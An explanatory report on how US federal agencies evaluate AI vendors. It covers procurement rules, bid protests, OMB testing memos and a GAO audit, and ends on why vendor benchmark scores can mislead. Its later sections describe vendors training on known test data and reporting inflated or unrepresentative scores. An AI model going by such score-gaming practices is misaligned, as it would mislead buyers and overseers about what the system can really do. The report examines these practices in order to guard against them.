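# How US government buyers test vendor claims about AI performance and safety

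## How does a US agency choose among AI vendors, and who can challenge the choice?

US federal agencies buy much of their software, including artificial intelligence (AI) systems, from private companies. Most of these purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the executive branch's rulebook for contracts. An agency publishes what it wants, vendors submit proposals, and officials compare the proposals and choose a winner. Officials call this process source selection. A losing vendor can file a protest, a formal legal challenge, and if it succeeds the agency may have to redo the comparison.

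AI vendors make claims in their proposals about how accurate and safe their products are. The agency has to decide how far to believe those claims, and its decision has to hold up if a vendor protests it. Few protest rulings so far depend on a score from an AI benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Much of the legal evidence therefore comes from disputes over demonstrations of ordinary software.

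### The solicitation

An agency that decides disability claims might want a system to summarise the medical records in each claimant's file. Some files run to hundreds of pages. Staff would read the summary first, so one that leaves out a diagnosis could lead the agency to wrongly deny someone a benefit.

The agency can talk to vendors before it asks for proposals. Part 15 of the FAR covers negotiated purchases, the usual route for anything complicated, and most agencies now follow a rewritten version, *FAR Overhaul - Part 15* (2025). The agency may ask vendors for information or circulate a draft of its requirements. It may also run an advisory round, in which vendors send short submissions and the agency tells each one whether it looks like a viable competitor. A vendor that gets a discouraging answer may still compete.

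The agency then issues a solicitation, which invites offers and sets out what the agency will evaluate and how. The agency has broad discretion over its evaluation factors, but it must consider quality in every competition and price in nearly every one. It must also consider past performance unless the contracting officer, the official who runs the purchase, records a reason not to. In the solicitation, the agency must list every factor and significant subfactor that will affect the award, with their relative importance. It must also tell vendors whether the non-price factors together count for significantly more than price, about the same, or significantly less.

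For the summarising system, the agency might list accuracy, security, past performance and price. If it doesn't define "accuracy", each vendor will submit whichever figure makes its system look best, and the agency may struggle later to mark a vendor down for a kind of error the list didn't mention.

The agency must also decide how to weigh price against quality. Suppose three vendors respond. Vendor A charges $4 million and meets every minimum requirement. Vendor B charges $6 million, and its summaries leave out fewer diagnoses than A's. Vendor C charges $9 million and leaves out the fewest. If the agency has chosen the "lowest price technically acceptable" method, A wins, and B and C get no credit for their better results. If it has chosen "highest technically rated with a fair and reasonable price", C wins if $9 million is a fair and reasonable price. In a best-value tradeoff, any of them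 could win, because the agency may pay more for a better proposal if it explains why the benefit is worth the extra money.

Outside the Defense Department, an agency may use the lowest-price method only when it would gain little or nothing from performance above the minimum. Contracting officers must avoid that method, as far as practicable, when they are mainly buying information technology services. A civilian agency buying an AI service will therefore usually need another method, and the tradeoff method is the most flexible.

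### The evidence an agency can use

An agency starts with vendors' written proposals. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), an arm of Congress that decides protests, described a demanding version in *General Dynamics Mission Systems, Inc* (2018). The Army was buying software for battlefield intelligence and gave vendors a table of about 70 performance requirements. For each one, the vendor had to state whether its product met it, explain briefly how, and link to a user guide or specification.

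In *The Revolutionary Overhaul of FAR Part 15* (2025), Vernon Edwards, a writer on government contracting, distinguishes between the offer in a proposal, which is a set of promises, and information that promises nothing. Much of what agencies evaluate is such information, and this normally includes published benchmark scores. A vendor that reports 94% on a public summarisation benchmark is describing a past result on somebody else's documents. It is not obliged to reach 94% on claimants' medical files unless the contract requires that accuracy.

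In a capability demonstration, the vendor's product performs set tasks before government evaluators. The Army had each vendor attempt 32 tasks live at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland, using scenarios and data that differed from the sample in the solicitation. Each task matched one of the 70 or so requirements, so the demonstrations tested less than half of what the vendors claimed on paper. The Army relied on documents for the rest.

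An oral presentation replaces part of the written proposal with a live session. The older FAR text, in *Subpart 15.1*, excludes pre-recorded video that allows no real-time exchange. In practice, a presentation can include a demonstration. When the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) bought an identity-card system, in the purchase behind GAO's *IDEMIA National Security Solutions, LLC* (2023), its "oral presentation" required vendors to show their software handling ten practice scenarios. It matters to a buyer who supplies the material. A vendor's engineer can explain how the summarising system copes with an illegible scan, or the evaluators can provide one and watch how the system handles it.

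A paid prototype comes closest to real use, but it takes the most time and money. The agency pays one or more vendors to set up a small working version, then tries it for weeks on its own documents. The overhauled Part 15 provides for this through a phased acquisition, in which the agency makes separate awards at each phase and can adjust its requirements in between. Another route is an other transaction agreement, which is used mostly for prototypes and falls outside the ordinary procurement rules. Vendors have less room to challenge these agreements because GAO generally reviews only whether the agency had the authority to use one.

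### Scoring and choosing

A team of evaluators, whose name varies, reads the proposals and watches any demonstrations. For example, the Department of Energy's *Source Selection Guide* (2025) describes a Source Evaluation Board for most purchases and a less formal Technical Evaluation Committee for some.

The team records strengths, weaknesses and deficiencies. Part 15 defines a weakness as a flaw that raises the risk of unsuccessful performance, a significant weakness as one that raises that risk appreciably, and a deficiency as a failure to meet a material requirement of the solicitation. It does not define a strength, but evaluators generally use the word for a feature that benefits the agency, often because it goes beyond the minimum. Edwards complains that even "flaw" is undefined and "means goodness knows what in context". For the summarising system, an invented medication in a test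 summary would probably count as a weakness, perhaps a significant one. If the solicitation required a log of every summary and the product kept none, that would be a deficiency.

The evaluators then turn these findings into ratings. The Army rated demonstrations on a five-step scale from outstanding to unacceptable, but rated the written technical narrative only as acceptable or unacceptable. DHS used a confidence scale, on which "high confidence" meant a high expectation that the vendor would do the job successfully. Ratings can hide differences between vendors. The two leading vendors in the DHS competition, IDEMIA and Guidehouse, both received high confidence for technical approach and for management, so DHS had to compare them using the written findings behind the ratings.

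The source selection authority, an official who uses the evaluation team's findings but exercises independent judgment, makes the final choice. At DHS, the vendors gave their presentations in June 2022, the evaluation team's chair signed its report in December, and the source selection authority decided on January 10, 2023. Guidehouse won at about $79.0 million against IDEMIA's $41.6 million. IDEMIA had the lower rating on past performance, the most important factor, and the authority concluded that Guidehouse's lower risk and added benefits justified its higher price. The authority had also found a "significant risk" in IDEMIA's presentation that the evaluators had not noted.

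An agency may award a contract based on the initial proposals if the solicitation allowed it. Otherwise, it narrows the field to a competitive range of vendors, tells them about the deficiencies and significant weaknesses in their proposals, and invites revised proposals. After the award, losing vendors can ask for a debriefing, in which the agency explains how it evaluated them.

### Who may protest, and how quickly

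A disappointed vendor can protest to the agency, to GAO, or to the US Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract and money claims against the government. Federal law limits GAO protests to an "interested party", meaning an actual or prospective bidder with a direct economic interest in the contract, so protests expose errors only when a competitor has something to gain. Vendor B in the imagined purchase would qualify if it could have won, but a disability-rights group worried about missing diagnoses would not.

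Under GAO's rules, a vendor must usually file a protest within ten days of learning the basis for it. If the vendor requests a debriefing that the law entitles it to, the ten days generally run from the debriefing.

The agency must also suspend work on the contract if GAO notifies it of a protest within ten days of the award, or within five days of the date the agency offered for a required debriefing, whichever is later. A senior official can override the suspension in writing, for urgent and compelling reasons or because continuing the work is in the country's best interests. A protest that arrives before the award delays the award, unless an official overrides the delay.

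GAO must rule on a protest within 100 days of filing. In the DHS case, the vendor filed on January 20, 2023, a week after its debriefing. The hundredth day fell on a Sunday, and GAO ruled on Monday, May 1.

When GAO decides a protest in the challenger's favour, it "sustains" the protest and recommends a remedy, such as a new evaluation. It cannot compel the agency to comply, though agencies nearly always do. Many disputes end before GAO rules because the agency takes corrective action, a step to fix the procurement. The Court of Federal Claims, unlike GAO, can issue binding orders. It has no 100-day limit and no automatic pause, so a vendor that wants the contract stopped has to persuade a judge to stop it.

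### What a protester has to show

GAO reviews whether the agency's evaluation was reasonable, followed the solicitation and procurement law, and was adequately documented. It does not re-evaluate proposals, so in the imagined purchase it would not read the summaries and decide whose were better. Vendor B would not win by arguing that its product deserved a higher rating, but it might win by showing that the evaluators marked it down for omitting a diagnosis that appears on page two of its summary.

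Disputes about whether the agency followed the solicitation often concern an unstated evaluation criterion, one that the agency used to judge proposals but the solicitation neither stated nor reasonably implied. Agencies have some latitude to consider details that the solicitation doesn't list as criteria. In the DHS case, the solicitation asked vendors to show that they could verify a person's identity remotely and described unstaffed remote enrolment as a major element of the system. IDEMIA demonstrated a different remote method and only mentioned the unstaffed one. GAO allowed the agency to count that as a risk because it was "reasonably and logically encompassed" within the stated factor. By the same reasoning, an agency that listed "accuracy of medical summaries" as a criterion could very likely penalise invented medications, but would have a harder time penalising slow output.

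The outcome of a protest can depend on the agency's documentation. GAO gives most weight to the contemporaneous record, meaning the notes, scores and reports that officials made during the evaluation. An agency may add detail after a protest if it is credible and consistent with that record. In the DHS case, the source selection authority stated after the protest that a primary concern had always been IDEMIA's own lack of experience with one kind of work. The earlier reports had instead described confusion over whether IDEMIA or its subcontractor would do that work, so GAO gave the new explanation little weight.

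Objections to the terms of the competition have their own deadline. A vendor must raise any problem that is apparent in the solicitation before proposals are due. After the Army rejected its proposal, General Dynamics argued that the demonstration rules made some tasks impossible. GAO answered that the company should have protested those rules before the closing date. The deadline lets the agency fix a bad test for every vendor while that is still easy, and it stops vendors from holding back an objection to use only if they lose. The Court of Federal Claims applies a similar rule. This can be harsh in AI purchases, since a vendor that thinks a planned test is too small or unrepresentative may have to object after seeing only a description of it.

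The protester must also show competitive prejudice, meaning the error could have changed the outcome. GAO requires only a "reasonable possibility" of this and resolves doubts in the protester's favour, while the court requires a "substantial chance" of winning the contract. DHS conceded that it had assigned one weakness to IDEMIA by mistake but argued that this made no difference. GAO found that the source selection authority had cited that weakness in the original decision document to help justify paying $37 million more. It declined to guess what DHS would have done without the error and sustained the protest. A vendor that trailed badly on every factor could prove a similar mistake and still lose the protest.

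### The FAR overhaul

Both of those rulings rest on an older version of the FAR. An April 2025 executive order directed officials to cut the regulation to what statute requires or sound procurement needs. The FAR Council, which oversees the text, issued replacement wording for Part 15 that September, and agencies adopted it through "class deviations", formal permissions to depart from the published rules. Jeffrey Koses, the senior procurement executive at the General Services Administration, told its buyers in *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 15* (2025) to use the new text from November 3, 2025. Johnson (2026) gave staff at the Department of Health and Human Services the same instruction in *FAR Class Deviation 2026-01 Amendment 2*.

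The FAR Council proposed a permanent version of Part 15 on September 18, 2026 and took comments until October 19, but gave no date for the final rule. The law firm Wiley reported in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) that virtually all agencies had adopted the deviations. For now, the old text remains in the Code of Federal Regulations, but most contracting officers work from the deviations.

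Statute still requires agencies to disclose their evaluation factors and judge proposals on those factors alone, so older rulings on unstated criteria should keep most of their force. The larger changes concern how officials talk to vendors during the competition. "Discussions" have become "negotiations", and after the required round with everyone in the competitive range, a contracting officer may continue with one vendor and not the others. The competitive range, which used to consist of the most highly rated proposals, now consists of those the contracting officer considers best suited for further negotiation.

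Clarifications, the limited exchanges that do not let a vendor revise its proposal, have also become broader. A contracting officer may now use them to ask about perceived weaknesses and request additional documents, as long as the price and other material elements stay the same. The officer does not have to give every vendor the same chance. That wording appears to let an agency ask one vendor for the test logs behind its benchmark score without asking the others. It is hard to predict whether a protest would overturn such a request. A commentary in George Mason University's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026) warns that the boundary between clarifications and negotiations will need careful legal analysis.

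The new definition of a deficiency may matter more to buyers of AI. Under the old definition, several significant weaknesses could together count as a deficiency if they made the risk of failure unacceptable. Koses notes that the new text drops the reference to unacceptable risk, which leaves only the failure to meet a material requirement. An agency that wants to be able to call an inaccurate summarising system deficient would therefore be wise to set a minimum accuracy level in the solicitation.

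Some "how to" procedures that the old FAR made mandatory are now advice in the *FAR Companion*, a guide that accompanies the overhaul, and buyers can use discretion in applying them.

The protest rules have changed less. Part 33 of the FAR now refers readers to GAO's own regulations, and Holland & Knight's *FAR Overhaul Series* (2025) notes that those regulations prevail in any conflict. The 100-day limit and the automatic pause come from statute, so a rewrite of the FAR cannot remove them. But the new Part 33 opens with a statement of purpose meant to discourage abuse of the system. According to PubKGroup's *FAR Council Releases Overhaul of FAR Part 33, Protests, Disputes, and Appeals*, the statement warns vendors against protesting to gain additional insight and incumbents against protesting to delay a handover.

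The most practical change is to protests that vendors file with the agency itself. Hogan Lovells' *FAR Council Releases Multiple RFO Proposed Rules* explains that, under the proposed rule, a vendor that asks for review by an official above the contracting officer could receive redacted copies of the technical evaluation and the source selection decision. It could then add new grounds of protest based on them. A vendor that suspects the evaluators misread its test results could therefore check without going to GAO. According to the procurement-law blog Inside Government Contracts, the overhaul's changes seem intended to make agency-level protests more appealing. The blog leaves open whether they will succeed, particularly where a vendor wants to file again at GAO afterwards.

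## What testing do federal rules ask for, and what do agencies do?

The FAR generally lets an agency choose an AI system from written proposals alone. The pressure to test comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for federal agencies. On April 3, 2025, OMB issued two companion memos. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI, and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, covers how they buy it. GAO, which audits agencies as well as deciding protests, still treated both memos as current policy in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), published in April 2026.

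OMB uses "must" for orders and "should" or "encouraged" for advice. It often softens orders with "to the greatest extent practicable".

M-25-22 applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025, and to older contracts that an agency renews or extends after that date. It doesn't cover intelligence agencies, national security systems or common commercial products with some AI inside. In OMB's example, the memo probably doesn't apply to a word processor that uses AI to correct spelling, but probably does apply to one that people use mainly for its AI features. The memo would cover the imagined system for summarising claimants' medical records.

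### Testing before the award

M-25-22 covers testing at two points before an agency signs a contract. During market research, agencies should, where practicable, seek detailed demonstrations and tests in conditions close to real use, including conditions specific to their own networks. When they evaluate proposals, they "must, to the greatest extent practicable, test proposed solutions" to learn what each product can and cannot do. OMB also tells them to consider building a test environment on government systems.

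An agency that could practicably test the competing products before award and doesn't is not following OMB's memo. GAO understates this duty in its audit, where a table lists such testing among the steps that OMB only encourages.

OMB does not specify, though, how many tasks a test needs, who should score it or what score is good enough. Agencies also do not have to record why they found testing impracticable. The agency buying the medical summary system could watch each vendor summarise three files, or run each system on 500, and claim in either case that it had tested them.

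Losing vendors probably can't do much to enforce the duty either. OMB states in a footnote to the companion memo that M-25-21 governs only agencies' own use of AI and creates no rights for the public. GAO decides protests based on the solicitation and procurement law, so a vendor that complained only that the agency had ignored an OMB memo would likely lose. It would have a much better case if the solicitation had promised a test and the agency had skipped it.

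In M-25-22, OMB also "strongly" encourages agencies to describe the results they want, rather than how the vendor should do the work, and to define measures of those results in advance. For the medical summaries, one measure might be the share of summaries that omit a diagnosis. Before an agency ties bonuses to such a measure, it must consider whether the measure reflects the real goal and whether it can capture the system's initial performance.

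### High-impact AI

Stricter rules apply to high-impact AI. OMB defines this in M-25-21 as AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to government services, or health and safety. In a footnote to M-25-22, OMB restates the definition with the narrower phrase "the primary basis" but defers to M-25-21, so the broader wording should govern.

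The medical summary system, for example, is very likely high-impact if staff decide claims mostly from the summaries, but the agency could argue that it isn't if they read the whole file and use the summary as an index. Having a person make the final decision doesn't settle the question, because under OMB's rules a system can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

For high-impact uses, M-25-21 requires agencies to run tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes before deployment, which can be well after the award. An agency could comply by signing a contract in March and testing the system in June, but by then the competition would be over and a bad result would be expensive to act on. Only M-25-22 calls for a test while the agency can still choose another vendor.

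OMB also requires the agency to complete an impact assessment before deployment. The assessment must state the system's purpose and expected benefit, supported by specific metrics or qualitative analysis, and describe the data behind the system and its likely effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who had no part in developing the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk.

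Many agencies will rent access to a vendor's model without seeing its code or training data. OMB still requires them to test it, which they can do by sending it questions and studying the answers, or by giving the vendor their test data and getting results back. The second option is hard to reconcile with M-25-22, which says vendors should not have access to test data. Once a vendor has the data, the agency can't be confident that a later version of the system wasn't trained on it.

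Agencies can avoid the high-impact rules in two ways. OMB exempts pilot programs that are limited in scale and duration, as long as the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. People who may interact with the AI should be able to opt out when possible, and the agency must still follow the normal practices where practicable. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement after finding, in a written assessment, that meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary.

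Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document that they were following these practices, and must stop using any high-impact AI that doesn't comply. In practice, how strictly the rules are applied depends a good deal on each agency. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argues that M-25-21's flexible, agency-driven approach makes consistent implementation harder than under the Biden administration's guidance.

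### Testing after the award

AI vendors update their products often, so results from tests run during the competition for a contract may soon apply to a model the agency no longer uses. M-25-22 therefore requires contracts to let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for instance every quarter. Vendors must provide the access and time needed for these evaluations.

The memo's most useful guidance for a buyer concerns test data. When agencies carry out "any independent evaluations", they must use data they have defined themselves. OMB also recommends, but does not require, that vendors have no access to this data and that it closely resemble what the system will handle in use. For the medical summaries, the agency would need its own set of claimants' files, including the illegible scans and the 400-page histories, and would keep them from every vendor.

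It is not quite clear whether this covers tests before the award. OMB put it in a list of contract terms, under ongoing testing and monitoring, and a contract term can't bind vendors who haven't signed yet. But the word "any" suggests that it applies more widely, and the reasons for keeping test data private are at least as strong during the competition, when every vendor has an incentive to prepare for the test.

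An agency may let the vendor run the evaluation instead. It must then monitor the work closely and demand results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, if practicable. OMB also encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before the vendor deploys it, and to require a return to the old version if the new one falls short.

M-25-21 has a separate monitoring rule for high-impact uses. Where feasible, OMB requires agencies to keep testing these uses and to have people review them periodically, looking for changes in the system, its data or how staff use it.

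### What changed from the 2024 guidance

The two 2025 memos replaced a pair from 2024. The earlier memo on AI use, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, had a paragraph headed "Overfitting to Known Test Data". A model overfits when it learns the peculiarities of particular examples and then does worse on new ones. If a test used data that a developer might have seen, including data the agency itself had released, the agency was to ensure, "as appropriate", that the vendor was not training its system directly on that data.

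That advice was optional in 2024, and it survived the change of administration as optional advice. In M-25-21, OMB encourages agencies, where practicable, to assess procured AI for overfitting to known test data and to make sure that vendors don't rely on the test data for training. According to a footnote, a model trained this way can look accurate in tests but perform worse in real use. OMB doesn't explain how an agency should check for this, which is a gap because a buyer usually can't inspect what a commercial model was trained on.

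The rule on private test data first appeared in OMB's *M-24-18* (2024), the earlier memo on buying AI. There it covered only AI that affected people's rights or safety, and it applied "to the extent practicable". M-25-22 strengthens the rule by applying it to all the AI systems the memo covers and dropping that qualification.

M-25-22 dropped or narrowed other testing provisions from M-24-18. For AI that affected rights or safety, M-24-18 told agencies to consider whether vendors must disclose how far their test data overlapped with their training data. A buyer would want this information before trusting a benchmark score, but M-25-22 doesn't mention it. M-24-18 also required an "objective and empirical basis" for choosing among general-purpose generative AI systems that several parts of an agency would share. Vendors of those systems had to document their tests, including the results of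 red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. M-25-22 has no equivalent requirement, although its general duty to test proposed products may serve some of the same purposes.

The rules on sharing test results are also narrower. M-24-18 barred contracts for rights- or safety-impacting AI from preventing agencies from disclosing how they tested the AI and what they found. M-25-22 protects only internal disclosure. If "internally" means within a single agency, a vendor could seek a contract term that stops the agency from sharing a poor result with other agencies, and each might then have to find the same fault again.

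### Disclosures for large language models

OMB added a third memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04), on December 11, 2025. It covers large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and carries out a July 2025 executive order that tells agencies to buy only models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The memo expires on December 11, 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

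The memo relies mainly on disclosure. An agency must get enough information from the vendor to judge whether the model meets the two principles, but M-26-04 doesn't require the agency to run a test of its own. Every solicitation for a large language model must ask for:

- the acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the model
- a model, system or data card, a document that often describes the model's training, known risks and benchmark scores
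- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

For agencies that want more, OMB suggests asking for the results and methods of the vendor's bias tests, and for benchmark scores that compare a model's answers to ambiguous and straightforward questions. It also suggests asking about red-teaming and the standing instructions that shape a model's answers. Agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output).

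Vendors will therefore routinely send benchmark scores to agencies. In a footnote, OMB says agencies may use the disclosures more broadly to evaluate offers, if the solicitation includes relevant evaluation factors. Suppose the agency buying the medical summaries asks for model cards only to check compliance, then marks a vendor down because its model card shows a low accuracy score. If accuracy wasn't among the evaluation factors, the vendor could argue in a protest that the agency had used an unstated evaluation criterion.

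The quality of the disclosures will vary. Many agencies buy models through resellers or as part of a larger software product, and OMB acknowledges that those sellers may depend on the original developer's willingness to share information. If a reseller has added its own filters or instructions, the developer's scores describe a somewhat different product. Agencies can ask about such changes but aren't required to.

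Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procurement policies. OMB tells them to make the disclosure requirements "material" to eligibility and payment, so they can terminate a contract if a vendor refuses to fix a violation. A critic in Lawfare noted that a White House official had promised "pretty harsh" repercussions for selling the government an inaccurate model, and complained that the administration had done nothing to put them into practice.

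### GSA's proposed contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-approved vendors and prices from which other agencies can order. A standard clause in those contracts would apply to many AI purchases at once. On March 6, 2026, GSA published a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which contracting officers would have had to insert in every solicitation and contract for AI capabilities.

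According to *AI for Government* (2026), an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, the draft covered performance standards, changes to AI systems, data and intellectual property, and it overrode conflicting terms in a vendor's commercial licence. The override could have helped agencies that test, because some software licences restrict what customers may do with test results.

Vendors objected. GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reported that GSA had postponed the clause to a later Schedule update and extended the comment period to April 3. On June 17, GSA published a substantially revised version, which now concerns safeguarding data within large language models. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists several concessions, including an exception to the documentation rules for trade secrets and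 a chance for vendors to fix a problem before GSA terminates a contract for cause.

The revised clause doesn't look like a major source of testing rights. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) describes it as covering data protection, intellectual property and ethical AI development. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) still described it as a proposal on July 20. Agencies don't need to wait for it, because M-25-22 already tells them to write testing rights into their contracts.

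### What GAO found in practice

The best public evidence of what agencies do is GAO's April 2026 audit. GAO studied 13 AI acquisitions at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs (VA) and at GSA, and analysed 44 related contracts and agreements. It also interviewed officials at the Department of Commerce. Officials at all five agencies told GAO they found it hard to work out how to test AI before and after an award.

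Because GAO chose the 13 cases for variety, they don't show how common any problem is. The contracts date from September 2018 to February 2025, before OMB issued M-25-22, so the audit shows what went wrong under earlier rules but doesn't show whether agencies follow the new ones.

One of the cases, VA's Automated Decision Support program, resembles the imagined purchase of medical summaries. The program uses AI to help assess veterans' benefit claims. Its officials told GAO that they had struggled to write effective evaluation factors because they had too little technical expertise. Ineffective factors are hard to repair, because if the published factors miss what matters, even a well-run test of the products may not help the agency choose the better one.

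In another VA case, officials did judge a product's performance, but only after paying a vendor to develop it. The SoKat Suicidal Ideation Engine read veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts, so that crisis responders could be alerted. VA concluded that it didn't improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost, and retired it in January 2023, before it entered production. This was arguably a success for evaluation, but VA kept no record of the lessons, even though it had several other AI projects on suicide prevention. GAO doesn't report how VA measured the improvement.

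Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of Homeland Security, found that a model for assessing disaster damage from aerial images had difficulty distinguishing between types of dwelling. They also expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. A test on images from one region could easily have missed this, which is why OMB wants test data to resemble the data in use. FEMA told the vendor what it had found but didn't document it, so colleagues using the same contract elsewhere might not have known about the weakness. GAO found that FEMA had chosen to keep using the vendor for another 12 months, but by February 2026 Homeland Security reported that it had retired the tool.

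A second FEMA project used generative AI to help draft plans for reducing the damage from future disasters. To meet its deadlines, FEMA bought the tool through an existing contract. That contract left little room for AI-specific terms, and officials told GAO they could not require the vendor to do any testing after the award. FEMA has since retired this tool too. GAO does not say why FEMA retired either tool, or whether the lack of testing played a part.

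More agencies could end up in FEMA's position. The administration is steering purchases towards existing government-wide contracts, partly because they are quicker. Senior VA officials told GAO that an ordinary FAR contract can take two years to award. An agency that orders from an existing contract saves much of that time but starts with terms someone else negotiated. If those terms don't cover testing, the agency may have to choose between buying quickly and having the right to check what it bought.

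Vendors sometimes add AI that no one in the government asked for. For example, GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor added a chatbot. GSA had stated no requirement for the chatbot, so it had nothing definite to test the chatbot against.

The military's Maven program, which analyses images to identify potential targets for people to assess, is a more encouraging example. The Defense Department first funded it without well-defined requirements because it wanted the technology quickly. Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs Maven, told GAO that this left them unable to hold vendors to their weekly deliverables. They said they awarded fairly small contracts to several vendors to test the products before committing to larger purchases, and they are now adding performance requirements before awarding follow-on contracts.

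Small trial contracts let an agency test products on its own work before committing to one. They also cost money and take staff time, and an agency making one modest purchase may not be able to justify several. GAO's account relies on what Maven officials reported and doesn't include results showing whether the trials led to better vendor choices. One of the clearest examples of testing before buying comes from an intelligence agency, which OMB's M-25-22 doesn't cover.

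Agencies also do little to learn from one another. M-25-22 tells them to contribute to a shared online repository of advice on buying AI, but GAO found that none of the four agencies behind the 13 acquisitions had a policy requiring staff to collect lessons systematically. Officials at all five agencies said they had to work out on their own how to buy AI. GAO recommended that the four change their policies, and all agreed. Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026.

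### Shared testing through USAi and CAISI

If every agency has to build its own tests, agencies will duplicate a lot of work. GSA could reduce this duplication through USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to several companies' generative AI models for chat and administrative work. GSA officials told GAO that they run a set of performance tests on leading models and track the results over time, partly to learn whether a new version of a model justifies its often much higher price.

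The officials also said they were running reliability tests on several AI products before awarding multi-year USAi contracts. The timing suggests the results are meant to inform the awards. GAO doesn't name the tests, give scores or identify an award that depended on them, so outsiders can't judge from its audit how demanding the tests are or how much they affect awards.

Even a very good general test would give a buyer only part of the information they need. A model might do well on USAi's tests and still leave diagnoses out of medical summaries, because such omissions depend on the claimants' files and the software around the model. GSA officials told GAO that high-impact uses need additional testing.

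GSA also made an agreement in 2026 with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. According to GAO, the center plans to evaluate security with agencies and companies and to develop methods that others can use. Its work could influence buyers. OMB's 2024 rules let agencies count the institute's test reports towards what they had to collect from vendors of general-purpose generative AI, but M-25-22 has no such provision.

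GAO's audit includes no results from joint testing by GSA and CAISI, and no award that relied on such results. A common test for every purchase seems unlikely. NIST officials told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests don't yet exist because AI services are too varied and complex.

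## Why can a vendor's benchmark score mislead a buyer?

Suppose a vendor bidding for the medical summary contract says in its proposal that its model scores 90%. The claim could be true and still be a poor guide to how the system will handle claimants' files. A model's score depends heavily on how it is tested, and the vendor chooses which score to report.

### What "90%" leaves open

The agency first needs to know which version of the model the vendor tested, because it may not be one the agency can buy. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently, ranked Google's newest model first on its overall index, but noted in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) that Google had so far released the model only to selected users. Sometimes the published score doesn't match the released product at all. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation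 metrics*, recalls that Meta denied boosting its Llama 4 scores by testing an internal version, but Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results.

The software around the model can matter even more. Testers usually run a model inside a harness, a set of tools for completing tasks. The foundation that created ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and got 99.9% with a powerful harness but 63% with the standard one, according to Forlini. The programmer Simon Willison explains that one of the benchmark's harnesses preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, which lets the model reuse earlier work. Both scores are correct, but the agency needs the one that matches the product on offer, and a vendor that puts another company's model inside its own software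 may never have measured that score.

Vendors also choose how much computing effort a model uses in a test. Many models can work longer on a problem, at a higher cost. OpenAI's launch page for Astra carried a disclaimer that the scores were "the maximum at any effort". In its own tests of Astra, Artificial Analysis (2026) spent $0.82 per task at the lowest effort setting and $3.26 at the highest. A vendor could quote the score from the highest setting and base its price on the lowest. OpenAI also told Forlini that an 11.5% score it had published for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. The original figure was 5.5%.

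A score can also mislead a buyer when it allows several attempts at each task. Willison reports that Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks in one reverse-engineering benchmark "within four attempts". A model that succeeds 70% of the time on each attempt would reach that figure if its attempts were independent, because it would fail all four only 0.8% of the time (0.3⁴). It would succeed on all four only 24% of the time. An agency that plans to summarise each file once needs the single-attempt rate. Astra's may be well above 70%, but the agency can't work it out from the four-attempt score.

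The agency should also ask what the test items were and how many the vendor used. OpenAI ran an internal test of how often Astra states false things and reported the result as a hallucination rate. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained to Forlini that the technical document didn't even give the number of items. The reported rate was 4.2% when the launch page appeared, 2% a few hours later and 4.2% again by the next day. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version, software and run. A difference of a few points is far larger relative to a rate of 4% than to a score of 90%.

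Finally, a vendor that runs its own tests can try several settings and keep the best result. It usually copies its rivals' scores from published leaderboards, so a comparison table in a proposal may mix results from different methods.

Outside testers have less reason to favour one product, but their choices about how to test and grade also affect scores. When Artificial Analysis (2026) changed how it graded answers in August 2026, most models' scores on its index moved by less than a point, and one rose by 2.7 points. Buyers often can't check such choices. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes private evaluators that hide some or all of their testing process.

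### What counts as a right answer

The metric, or scoring rule, can make the same performance look excellent or poor. Suppose an AI system summarizes claimants' files that each contain ten diagnoses, and it catches each diagnosis 90% of the time. The vendor can truthfully claim that the system catches 90% of diagnoses. But if the misses are independent, only about 35% of the summaries will include all ten (0.9¹⁰).

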